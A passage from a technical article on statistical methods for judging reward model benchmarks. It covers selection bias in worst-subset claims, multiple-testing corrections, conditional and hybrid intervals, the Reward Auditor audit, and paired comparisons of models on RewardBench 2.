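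The two bounds also give benchmark designers different incentives. Himmelreich and colleagues note that the optimist's bound can fall as data are added, so someone who wants a high figure has a reason not to collect more. When they trained models on growing shares of each dataset, the optimist's bound mostly rose. We can infer little about benchmarks from that result, because their models had more data to learn from, whereas adding test pairs doesn't change a reward model. If Precise Instruction Following gained 900 items and the top model's score stayed the same, the upper end of its interval would fall from 75% to 70% and the lower end would rise from 59% to 63%. A designer who reports the lower end as the headline figure therefore benefits from adding items to the weakest subset.

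## Claims about a subset singled out after the results are in

Papers that report a reward model's lowest observed score often also name the subset it came from and describe the model as weak there. The limits in the previous section apply to the worst-group accuracy $p_{\min}$. The accuracy on the named subset is a different quantity, and it needs separate treatment because the papers use the test results to choose the subset.

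Write $\hat g$ for the group with the lowest observed score. Its true accuracy $p_{\hat g}$ cannot be below the worst-group accuracy, so in every sample

$$p_{\hat g}-\hat p_{\hat g}\;\ge\;p_{\min}-\hat p_{\hat g}$$

On average, the observed score therefore understates the accuracy on the named subset by at least as much as it understates the worst-group accuracy, and the gap can be considerably larger. With five groups of 100 pairs again, one with a true accuracy of 74% and four with 80%, the expected lowest score is about 72.7%, which is 1.3 points below the worst-group accuracy. But the weak group scores lowest in only about 64% of tests. In the others, the tester names a group whose true accuracy is 80%. The true accuracy of the named group therefore averages about 76.1%, which is 3.4 points above its average observed score.

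The subset on which a reward model looked worst tends to do better on a retest. Economists call the same effect in the opposite direction the winner's curse, where the option that looked best in a trial tends to do worse afterwards. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) illustrates it with JOBSTART, a trial of job training for school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. In simulations based on the trial's results, the estimated effect at the best-looking site was too high about 85% of the time, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

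### Searching for a weak spot

If a reward model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of 20 separate groups, and a tester checks each group for accuracy significantly below 80% at the 5% level, the chance of finding at least one false "weak spot" is $1-0.95^{20}\approx64\%$, the same as for the uncorrected upper limits in the previous section.

With 100 pairs per group, a score below about 73.4% counts as significant. The expected lowest of the 20 scores is 72.5%, so a test of a model that is equally good on every group will typically show a significant weakness in at least one.

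Most searches cover more than 20 groups. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, count the candidates in a simple search of clinical trial data. They cut two continuous measurements at four points each and allow conditions such as "above this cut" or "below that one", alone or in pairs, which gives up to 136 subgroups. A tester who cut reward model pairs by length gap and prompt length in the same way would expect up to $136\times0.05=6.8$ false alarms from a uniformly good model. The groups overlap, which changes how the false alarms cluster but not their expected number.

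Software for automatic slice discovery goes further and builds the groups from the results, for instance by growing a decision tree that separates pairs the model gets right from pairs it gets wrong. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a similar procedure, in which a regression tree chooses a region of the data and the analyst computes an ordinary 90% interval for the region's mean from the same data. They also simulated picking the best of several candidates. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true value.

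| How the analyst chose the target | No real differences (%) | Medium differences (%) | Strong differences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several candidates | 0.9 | 77.9 | 88.8 |
| Region found by a regression tree | 35.8 | 88.7 | 91.0 |

Ordinary confidence intervals work when the differences between subsets are so large that the search would pick the same subset in almost any sample, but they fail badly when there are no real differences.

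It is hard to correct for choosing a subset by browsing errors by hand. For example, a developer reads 50 pairs that the reward model got wrong, notices that six involve dates, and reports low accuracy on "questions about dates". Nobody can count the patterns the developer would have noticed, so the number of tests to correct for is unknown.

Checking that the pattern holds in both halves of the same data does not help much either. León and Anderson describe a screen that randomly splits a subgroup in half many times and keeps it if both halves show the effect in, for example, 90% of the splits. They show that this is roughly equivalent to requiring the original estimate to clear the threshold by 1.64 standard errors. The screen is therefore roughly an ordinary 5% test, with the same 64% chance of a false alarm over 20 groups.

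### Naming the group first, or splitting the data

The simplest fix is to name the group before looking at the results. An ordinary Wilson interval then has its stated coverage for that group. Precise Instruction Following is usually the lowest-scoring domain on RewardBench 2, so a tester with a new reward model can reasonably name it in advance. Fixing only the list of groups in advance helps less, because the tester still uses the results to pick the lowest-scoring group.

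A tester can't name in advance a failure that nobody has thought of, but sample splitting allows a search for one after the results are in. The tester searches one half of the data by any method, including browsing errors, then scores the chosen group on the other half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, an ordinary confidence interval is valid there whatever group the search produced. On benchmarks that build several pairs from one prompt, such as RM-Bench, the tester has to split by prompt, or the two halves will share content.

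Splitting the data makes both the accuracy estimate and the search for the weakest group less reliable. A group with 100 pairs keeps 50 for scoring, which widens the 95% margin at 80% accuracy from ±7.8 to ±11.1 points. In the example with one group at 74% and four at 80%, a search on 50 pairs per group finds the weak one in about 51% of tests, compared with 64% on the full data. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in the JOBSTART simulations, where choosing the site on half the data cut the average true effect of the chosen site by over 25%. Splitting the smallest benchmark subsets leaves very few pairs. Half of MT Bench Easy is 14 pairs, and even 14 wins out of 14 have a Wilson lower limit of only 78%.

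### Correcting for every group examined

A tester who wants to use all the data can correct for the number of groups. A group's p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if the group is not weak. With ten groups, the Bonferroni correction from the previous section flags a group as weak only if its p-value is at most 0.005. Holm's method sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/10$, the next with $0.05/9$ and so on, and flags groups until a p-value exceeds its cut-off. Both methods keep the chance of wrongly flagging any group at or below 5%, and Holm's never flags fewer groups than Bonferroni.

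The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It compares the $k$-th smallest of $L$ p-values with $0.05\,k/L$, finds the last one that is at or below its cut-off, and flags that group and all those before it. The table applies the three methods to ten made-up groups but does not show the four with p-values above 0.1.

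| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| **Groups flagged** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Without correction, the tester would flag six groups. If no group is really weak, every flag is a false alarm, so Benjamini–Hochberg also keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. When some groups are weak, it allows a few false alarms to find more of the weak groups. This suits a developer who will look into every flagged group anyway, but is less suited to a published claim about a single subset. The standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively correlated.

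Bonferroni intervals use the same idea. For 20 groups, they replace the multiplier 1.96 with 3.02, which widens the margin for 100 pairs at 80% accuracy from ±7.8 to ±12.1 points. For 136 groups the margin is ±14.2 points, so counting every group examined adds only about 2 points. Small groups are a bigger problem. Correcting for RewardBench's 23 subsets gives a margin of about ±23 points at 80% accuracy on the 28 pairs of MT Bench Easy, which is too wide to separate a serious weakness from an excellent score.

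Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infer-and-widen, or not?* that these intervals are inefficient because they stay centred on the biased score and have to be wide enough to make up for the bias. Newer methods give narrower intervals by correcting only for groups that had a realistic chance of coming out lowest. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) takes this approach, and one of its examples is the subgroup for which a treatment looks most promising. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also gives reasonably tight intervals for the near-winners, which for a reward model would be the subsets just above the lowest.

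Bonferroni intervals guarantee coverage only on average over every selection the data might have produced, so coverage can be lower when the selection is wrong. Neufeld and colleagues simulated several candidates, one of which was truly best by four standard errors, and computed a 90% Bonferroni interval for whichever candidate came out on top. The intervals contained the true value in 98.3% of all simulations, but in only 81.1% of those where the wrong candidate won. Ordinary intervals never contained it in those cases. For a reward model, the wrong candidate is a decent subset that had bad luck, so the interval is least reliable when the apparent weak spot is a false alarm.

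Whether this matters depends on who uses the result. Hoff and Tokdar (2025), in *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, give the example of a county that uses test scores to single out an underperforming school. The superintendent may be content with intervals that are right on average over whichever school comes out worst, but the school's staff want an interval that is right when their school is the one selected.

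### Conditional and hybrid intervals

An interval that is valid conditional on the selection gives the staff what they want. Suppose the lowest group scored $x$, the next lowest scored $y$, and the standard error is $\sigma$. Since this group could only come out lowest by scoring below $y$, its score follows a normal distribution cut off at $y$. If the group's true accuracy is $p$, the probability of a score of $x$ or lower is

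$$\frac{\Phi\big((x-p)/\sigma\big)}{\Phi\big((y-p)/\sigma\big)}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The 95% conditional interval contains every $p$ for which this probability lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. When $y$ is far above $x$, the denominator is close to 1 and the interval is practically the ordinary one. For the top model on RewardBench 2, whose two lowest domains are 11 points apart, conditioning raises the upper limit by only about 0.3 points.

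When the two lowest scores are close, the interval becomes very wide. Given the selection, the lowest score had to fall below $y$ whatever the true accuracy, so a score just under $y$ is almost as compatible with a very high accuracy as with a modest one. Berman and colleagues note that the width can be infinite. Hoff and Tokdar prove that, for normal data, any interval that guarantees its coverage conditional on the selection has infinite expected width, so no other method with this guarantee avoids the problem.

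The hybrid interval of Andrews and colleagues gives up the conditional guarantee to keep from becoming extremely wide. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains the idea using a "good" event, in which all the scores are close to their true values.

1. The tester computes Bonferroni-type intervals for all the groups with a very small error rate $\beta$, such as 0.5%.
2. The tester then computes a conditional interval for the lowest group, assuming also that its true accuracy lies inside its interval from step 1. The coverage for this step is $(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)$, which is 95.5% for $\alpha=5\%$.
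3. The assumption holds with probability at least $1-\beta$, so the overall coverage is at least $(1-\beta)\times(1-\alpha)/(1-\beta)=1-\alpha$.

The result is never wider than the interval from step 1. The table compares 95% intervals for the lowest-scoring of five groups when its score is 75% and each group's standard error is 4 points. The ordinary interval is 67.2% to 82.8% in every row.

| Next lowest score (%) | Bonferroni (%) | Conditional (%) | Hybrid (%) |
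|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 64.7 to 85.3 | 67.2 to 83.6 | 67.0 to 83.7 |
| 78 | 64.7 to 85.3 | 67.4 to 95.4 | 67.2 to 87.9 |
| 76 | 64.7 to 85.3 | 68.8 to over 100 | 68.5 to 88.1 |

The hybrid interval is clearly shorter than the Bonferroni interval when one group stands out and about the same length when two groups are close. The conditional interval is useless in the last row.

Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default unless someone needs the conditional guarantee. In their largest application, they estimated how much moving to the most promising neighbourhoods in 50 American regions would raise children's later income. The ordinary intervals were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. The hybrid method lowered the average estimated gain by about a sixth, from 12.25 percentile points to 10.27.

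Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, keep the conditional guarantee by making the selection slightly random. Their method usually picks the top candidate but sometimes a close competitor, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the score drops. Knowing these probabilities exactly lets them correct for the selection without cutting the distribution off sharply at the runner-up. In their first example, the standard conditional intervals were 496% longer than theirs. In benchmark reports, however, two laboratories with identical results could name different subsets as the worst.

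### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed application of these ideas to reward models. It fixes ten changes to the test pairs in advance, rather than searching for weak subsets, and tests whether each change lowers the reward model's confidence in the right answer.

Their measure is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen answer is better, which they call the model's confidence. For each pair $i$ they compute it before the change ($M_i$) and after it ($M_i'$), and take the drop $\Delta_i=M_i-M_i'$. Two statistics summarise the $N$ drops:

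$$\hat e=\frac{\text{mean}(\Delta)}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\qquad\qquad \hat t=\hat e\,\sqrt N$$

The effect size $\hat e$ measures how large and consistent the drop is, and $\hat t$ measures how strong the evidence for it is. The p-value comes from a paired permutation test. If the change had no effect, each drop would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test randomly flips the signs of the drops $B$ times and recomputes $\hat t$ each time. If $c$ of these values are at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. If all five of five pairs show a positive drop, only one of the 32 possible sign patterns gives a value as large as the observed one, so the exact p-value is $1/32\approx3\%$. Comparing within pairs removes the variation in difficulty between pairs, which makes the test much more sensitive than comparing two separate samples.

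A model fails on a given change if the p-value is below 5% and the effect size exceeds a tolerable margin $m$ set by the user. The margin is not entirely consistent, because Zang and colleagues define it as a drop in average confidence but compare it with $\hat e$, which divides the drop by its standard deviation. The test also checks only for a drop greater than zero, so a significant result does not establish that the true drop exceeds $m$.

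Five of the changes affect the prompt: emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five rewrite the answers with synonyms, at greater length, in Markdown, in another language, or in another language with added length and Markdown. Zang and colleagues ran all ten on 26 reward models and five parts of RM-Bench (Chat, Code, Math and the two parts of Safety). That makes 1,300 tests, of which about 65 would be significant at the 5% level by chance if none of the changes had an effect.

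To limit false alarms, they use a group-aware version of Benjamini–Hochberg. The ordinary procedure uses the same cut-off for every test at a given rank. Theirs divides the cut-off for test $i$ by a weight $\hat w_i$, the estimated probability that the change has no effect:

$$\hat p_i\le\frac{\alpha\,k}{L\,\hat w_i}$$

If the data suggest that half of the answer rewrites have an effect but almost none of the prompt changes do, the cut-off for the rewrites is about twice as high as for the prompt changes. This increases sensitivity, but their theorem then bounds the false discovery rate by $\alpha$ plus additional terms instead of by $\alpha$.

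On the Chat pairs, translating the answers significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so in 20. Zang and colleagues infer that the models rely more on surface wording than on meaning. But the rejected answers in RM-Bench Chat differ from the chosen ones by inserted factual errors, and replacing key words could blur some of these errors, which would justify lower confidence. Zang and colleagues also describe greater length as a significant challenge, yet it significantly lowered confidence in only four models and raised it on average in 13. Models were fairly stable on math and code and much less so on chat and safety.

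They then tested whether the audit predicts the results of training. They used five reward models with low audited risk and five with high risk to each train two copies of Llama 3 8B, one in a clean environment and one with the same kinds of changes. GPT-5 judged how often the second copy beat the first. The rank correlation with this win rate was −0.881 for audited risk but only −0.261 for the change in preference accuracy. With ten models, the rough 95% intervals overlap, at −0.97 to −0.56 and −0.77 to 0.44. Picking models from the two ends of the risk scale also tends to strengthen the correlation for risk more than the one for accuracy. The result is encouraging for the audit but doesn't show which measure predicts better.

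Reward Auditor tests for degradation, not for worst-group accuracy. A model whose average confidence in the right answer is 0.55 both before and after a change passes, although it is hardly better than guessing, while a model that drops from 0.95 to 0.90 may fail. Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores. A gap of 1 point gives a confidence of 0.73, and multiplying all the scores by ten raises it to more than 0.9999 without changing any wins or losses. The audit is a useful addition to group accuracies but cannot replace them. Its paired test and its correction for multiple tests would work equally well on wins and losses.

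### Small groups and retests

The main objection to all these corrections is that they make tests miss real failures, especially in small groups. Suppose that 19 of 20 groups have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 70%. With 100 pairs in the weak group, an uncorrected 5% test flags it about 77% of the time, and a Bonferroni test only 39%. With 30 pairs, the uncorrected test flags it about 40% of the time and the Bonferroni test about 10%. Prompts in a less common language or about a rare medical condition are likely to form small groups, so a strict correction would usually miss failures in the groups with the least data. Missing a failure there may also do more harm than a false alarm, which takes up some of a developer's time.

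The objection is a good reason not to treat an uncorrected flag as a finding, or a corrected non-finding as a clean bill of health. It does not force a choice between them, because a tester can flag groups freely and then retest each flagged group on new pairs. The retest needs no correction for the search, since the new pairs had no influence on the choice. In the example with 20 good groups, the first round produces one false flag on average, and each false flag survives a 5% retest one time in 20. The expected number of false confirmations is

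$$20\times0.05\times0.05=0.05$$

so the chance of any is at most 5%, the same guarantee that Bonferroni gives. About 155 new pairs are enough to detect an accuracy of 70% instead of 80% nine times out of ten. Together, the two rounds find the weak group about 69% of the time if it started with 100 pairs and 36% if it started with 30, compared with 39% and 10% for Bonferroni. The retest costs new pairs only for the groups that the first round flagged.

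For a retest on new pairs to work, the tester has to define the group in writing before collecting the pairs, and must not select them by whether the reward model fails on them. The new pairs should also come from the same source as the old ones, and the JOBSTART trial shows why. Participants at its best site, in San Jose, earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. When the US Department of Labor copied the programme at 12 other sites, the estimated effect was −$1,135, with a standard error of $1,315. Andrews and colleagues applied their corrections to the original result and found that the winner's curse alone could not explain the difference. Only four of the 12 sites had followed the original programme closely, and the participants and the job market were different too. Similarly, a reward model can score better on a weak subset when the new prompts come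 from a different source, yet still fail on the original kind of prompt.

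## Ranking reward models by their worst group

A developer usually tests several reward models and keeps one, and the choice can depend on whether the ranking uses average or worst-group accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, all 21 leading models score lowest on Precise Instruction Following, so ranking them by worst domain means ranking them on that domain's 160 items. The table shows six of the 21 models.

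| Reward model | Average (%) | Rank by average | Precise Instruction Following (%) | Rank by lowest domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 1 | 66.3 | 1 |
| LMUnit-72B | 82.1 | 2 | 54.4 | 4 (tied) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 5 | 61.9 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7 | 7 | 57.5 | 3 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 8 | 37.2 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 14 | 54.4 | 4 (tied) |

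LMUnit-72B, a judge that Contextual AI built on the language model Qwen2.5 72B, has a higher average score than Gemini 2.5 Pro but a lower worst-domain score. Across all 21 models, the rank correlation between average and worst-domain scores is about 0.57, even though the worst domain makes up a sixth of the average.

Two 2026 studies, one by Lail and Markham and the other by Yue and colleagues, also found that the judges they tested did worst on this domain. The judges' scores don't fit into the 2025 ranking because the two studies scored ties differently or used fewer items.

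Many places in the ranking depend on a few items. Six of the 21 models score between 40.3% and 42.8%, a difference of four items, and three of those score exactly 41.9%.

### Comparing two models on the same items

LMUnit-72B gets 87 of the 160 items right and Gemini 2.5 Pro gets 99. The usual test for a difference between two proportions adds up the variances of the two scores:

$$z=\frac{0.619-0.544}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.619\times0.381}{160}+\dfrac{0.544\times0.456}{160}}}\approx\frac{0.075}{0.055}\approx1.4$$

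This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17, so the 12-item gap is weak evidence that Gemini is better on this domain.

The formula assumes that each model had its own random sample of items. In fact both models judged the same 160 items, and an item that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A paired comparison uses this. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first model gets right and $c$ the number that only the second gets right. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the difference in accuracy, which is $(b-c)/n$. Its standard error is

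$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The noise therefore depends on how often the models disagree. If they are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and McNemar's test compares $(b-c)/\sqrt{b+c}$ with a standard normal distribution. With few disagreements, the exact sign test is safer. It computes the probability of a split at least this uneven in $b+c$ fair tosses:

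$$p=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

The published percentages for Gemini and LMUnit imply that $b-c$ is 12, but $b+c$ could be anything from 12 to 134. The table shows how much the p-value depends on $b+c$.

| Items on which exactly one is right | Only Gemini right | Only LMUnit right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 0.012 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | 0.043 |
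| 50 | 31 | 19 | 0.12 |
| 78 | 45 | 33 | 0.21 |

The last row shows roughly what to expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, and its p-value is close to that of the unpaired test. The reversal is significant at the 5% level only if the models disagree on 30 items or fewer. Disagreements are easy to count from the item-by-item results, so benchmark reports should publish those results along with the percentages.

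Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation*, did report the counts. They studied judges that see all four answers to a RewardBench 2 Factuality prompt at once and sometimes change their choice when the order changes. Their method shows the same judge the answers in seven different orders and combines the scores and rankings. They compared it with a single query on 300 items. The last two columns compare their exact sign test with an unpaired test computed from the same accuracies.

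| Judge | Single query (%) | Seven orders (%) | Items improved | Items made worse | Paired p-value | Unpaired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.00 | 91.33 | 21 | 5 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.33 | 89.67 | 17 | 7 | 0.064 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.4's result changed on only 26 items, whereas two unrelated judges with the same accuracies would have disagreed on about 61. The 95% interval for its gain is about 2 to 9 points with a paired analysis and about 0 to 10 with an unpaired one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for Claude is weaker. They also pooled the two judges to get 38 improvements, 12 regressions and a p-value of 0.0003, but that calculation assumes the two judges' results are independent, which they may not be.

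Pairing helps this much because the two versions share the same underlying language model. Two reward models from different laboratories will usually disagree more often, so pairing will help less. The sign test also can't handle partial credit for tied marks, because it requires every item to be right or wrong. A permutation test that randomly flips the signs of the per-item differences, like the one in Reward Auditor, handles partial credit. On RM-Bench, the test should flip the sign of each prompt's average difference, because the nine pairs for a prompt are not independent.

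A full ranking of the 21 models involves 210 pairwise comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them lowers the cut-off to about 0.00024. The difference between Gemini and LMUnit would not pass even in the most favourable row of the table, where the split is 12 items to none. A developer who only wants to know whether one new model beats the current one is making a single comparison and doesn't need the correction.

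### Models with different worst groups

Gemini and LMUnit have the same worst domain, so comparing their lowest scores compares them on the same items. Their scores on the other domains look quite different. The table gives unpaired 95% margins, which are probably too wide, and it leaves out Ties.

| Domain | Items | LMUnit-72B (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Gemini minus LMUnit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
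| Factuality | 475 | 87.2 | 75.5 | −11.7 ± 4.9 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | 54.4 | 61.9 | +7.5 ± 10.8 |
| Math | 183 | 72.7 | 89.8 | +17.1 ± 7.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 91.3 | 88.1 | −3.2 ± 4.0 |
| Focus | 495 | 96.8 | 80.5 | −16.3 ± 3.8 |

After a Holm correction over the five domains, Gemini is clearly better on Math, and LMUnit is clearly better on Factuality and Focus. The evidence for a difference is weakest on Precise Instruction Following, the domain that decides the worst-domain ranking.

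If the developer drops Precise Instruction Following because no application needs it, LMUnit's lowest score becomes 72.7% on Math and Gemini's becomes 75.5% on Factuality. The models then have similar worst scores, with Gemini 2.8 points ahead, but this compares LMUnit's maths with Gemini's fact-checking. Gemini leads by 17 points on Math, and LMUnit leads by 12 points on Factuality.

The difference of minima always lies between the two models' differences on their worst groups. Let $u_g$ and $v_g$ be the two models' accuracies on group $g$, and let $i$ and $j$ be their respective worst groups. Then $u_i\le u_j$ and $v_j\le v_i$, so

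$$v_j-u_j\;\le\;\underbrace{v_j-u_i}_{\text{difference of minima}}\;\le\;v_i-u_i$$

In the example, the three numbers are −11.7, 2.8 and 17.1. If the models have the same worst group, all three are equal, and the difference of minima is the difference in accuracy on that group. The further apart the two outer numbers are, the less useful a single figure is to the developer, who needs the difference for each group.

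Pairing also stops helping when the two models have different worst groups, because their lowest scores come from different items. The margin of error on the 2.8-point gap is about ±7.5 points. The bias from taking the minimum can also differ between the models and so fail to cancel, which is how model B came out ahead of model A in the earlier example. A bootstrap that redraws prompts and recomputes both minima has the same problem as before when either model has nearly tied groups.

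### A published interval for a worst-group difference

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) gives a good example of how to report such a comparison, though it studies the output that different groups of people receive and doesn't test reward models. In one experiment, algorithms learned which of four coffees to serve from one simulated comparison per person, based on real ratings from 3,369 respondents. One method, GLHF, can serve each group a different mixture of coffees, while the main baseline, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), serves everyone the same mixture.

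The distortion for each of six overlapping groups is the average rating the group would get from its best fixed mixture, divided by the average rating it gets from the algorithm. The best fixed mixture is chosen from those within a set distance of equal shares. A distortion of 1 means the algorithm does as well for the group as that mixture, and higher values are worse.

1. They divided the respondents into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and rotated through all ten. Ten repeats with new divisions gave 100 train-test splits, each with 50 random seeds.
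2. For every split and seed, they took each method's highest distortion over the six groups and subtracted one from the other.
3. They averaged the differences over the seeds and then over the splits.
4. They widened the interval to allow for the overlap between splits, which share most of their training data.

With $S^2$ as the variance of the 100 split averages, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\Big)S^2}$$

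The second term is about 1/9, which makes the standard error about 3.5 times as large as it would be for 100 independent results. Mean worst-group distortion was 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF, a paired difference of 0.202 (95% interval 0.151 to 0.253). Without the correction, the interval would have been about 0.187 to 0.217.

Brodkey and colleagues also report the paired difference for each group, with a Holm adjustment over the six groups. GLHF was significantly better in all six, so its gain in the worst group did not come with a loss in another. Their comparison of two ways of collecting data for GLHF shows the benefit of pairing. The worst-group distortions differed only slightly (1.0913 and 1.0795), but the interval for the paired difference (0.0071 to 0.0165) excluded zero.

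Each test part has only about 48 respondents aged 45 and over, so its highest group distortion is too high on average, for the same reason that the lowest of several accuracies is too low. This bias probably differs between the methods. The researchers chose the groups partly because their preferences differed from those of the whole population, after exploring the coffee data, and they note that the intervals don't cover the uncertainty from that choice. For two reward models, the same report would give each model's lowest score, the paired difference between those scores with an interval, and a table of paired differences for all groups.

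### The best of many lowest scores

Developers usually compare more than two models. They save checkpoints during training, try several learning rates and keep the candidate with the best score. If they choose by worst-group accuracy and report the winner's score on the same data, the winner's curse biases that score upward.

Suppose $K$ candidates all have a true accuracy of $p$ on a clearly worst group, with standard error $\sigma$, and their results on the same item have correlation $\rho$. The shared part of the luck affects all candidates equally and doesn't influence which one wins. The expected score of the winner is therefore

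$$p+m_K\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $m_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals. With 20 candidates at 45% on 160 items, the winner's expected score is about 52% if the results are independent and about 50% if the correlation is 0.5. The developer would see an improvement of five to seven points where there is none.

When several groups are nearly tied, this upward bias counteracts the minimum bias. Suppose 20 candidates each have a true accuracy of 80% on each of five groups of 100 pairs. Each candidate's lowest score averages about 75%. If the candidates' results are independent, the highest of these 20 lowest scores averages about 80%, so the two biases happen to cancel. With 100 candidates, the highest averages about 81.4%, which is above every candidate's true worst-group accuracy of 80%.

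Some selection of this kind affects the RewardBench 2 results. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts for each language model judge, one asking it to rate each answer and one asking it to pick the best of four, and reported the better result. They also trained 120 reward models and listed the top one for each of 18 combinations of base model and training data. They had not tuned these models for the benchmark, but each listed score is still the best of several. Selection can also happen before a model reaches a benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the original RewardBench and on RewardBench 2 agree less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and they suggest that the outside models may have adapted to the older benchmark.

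Their experiments with training length show that the lowest score can be of little use for comparing checkpoints. The table gives the Precise Instruction Following score after one, two and three passes through the training data (epochs), with the six-domain average in brackets. Tulu is an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which also published the Tulu preference data.

| Base model, data and learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
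|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data, 0.000001 | 37.5 (57.2) | 41.2 (60.1) | 31.9 (60.0) |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data, 0.000003 | 37.5 (60.0) | 35.6 (63.5) | 35.6 (61.9) |
| Tulu 3 8B, Tulu data, 0.00002 | 35.6 (55.6) | 37.5 (52.9) | 31.2 (49.8) |
| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork data, 0.000003 | 41.9 (65.6) | 37.5 (66.7) | 40.0 (66.1) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Tulu data, 0.000003 | 38.1 (63.4) | 31.9 (63.7) | 32.5 (62.2) |

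The average and the Precise Instruction Following score favour the same number of epochs in only one of the five rows, the first. Chance explains most of this apparent conflict between average and worst-group accuracy. The 15 Precise Instruction Following scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points. If all 15 models were equally good, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.8 points for independent results and somewhat less for correlated ones. Three epochs may be slightly worse than one, since the mean scores are 34.2% for three epochs and 38.1% for one.

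In the first row, training for three epochs instead of two lowered the worst-domain score by 9.3 points and the average by almost nothing. Malik and colleagues also used these two reward models to train language models, which scored 60.1 and 59.6 on average over nine tasks. If the worst-domain gap was real, it hardly affected the language models' scores on these tasks.

Choosing a model on one part of the data and testing it on another (sample splitting) removes the upward bias, as it does for a weak spot found by searching. A public benchmark therefore can't serve as both the selection set and the final test.

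### Which score to select on

Scoring the chosen model on separate test data avoids selection bias in its score, but doesn't improve the choice. If the lowest group score is noisy, a developer who selects by it may pick a poor model, so selecting by a smoother criterion can lead to better worst-group accuracy. Two studies have tested this, both on ordinary classifiers.

Mussard and colleagues tuned a classifier on their texture images by three criteria: plain accuracy, lowest group accuracy and the mean of the three lowest group accuracies. They then measured worst-group accuracy on test images, with 50 runs for each setting. With 16 or more groups, tuning on the mean of the three lowest gave better worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single lowest. With 64 groups, even plain accuracy was a slightly better criterion than the lowest group accuracy. They explain that the lowest score is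 often close to zero with so many groups, so the tuning software gets almost the same value for every configuration it tries and has nothing to guide its search.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, studied models that predict a review's star rating from its text. Each group was one reviewer, and the test reviewers did not appear in the training or validation data. They trained 16 versions of a model, ranked them by each of several validation criteria, and compared each ranking with the ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test reviewers.

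One of their criteria, discounted cumulative gain, comes from the evaluation of search engines. It sorts the groups from the highest loss $\ell_{(1)}$ downward and adds up the losses with decreasing weights:

$$\mathrm{DCG}@k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\ell_{(i)}}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

The worst group has weight 1, the second worst 0.63 and the third worst 0.5. With hundreds of reviewers, the same weights were applied to percentiles of the group scores instead of individual groups. The table gives the distance between the validation and test rankings, where lower is better. Two random orderings of 16 models would typically be about 26 apart.

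| Validation criterion | Amazon reviews | IMDB reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group accuracy | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average accuracy | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| Accuracy at the 10th percentile of groups | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Discounted gain, worst 10 percentiles | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Discounted gain, worst 50 percentiles | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

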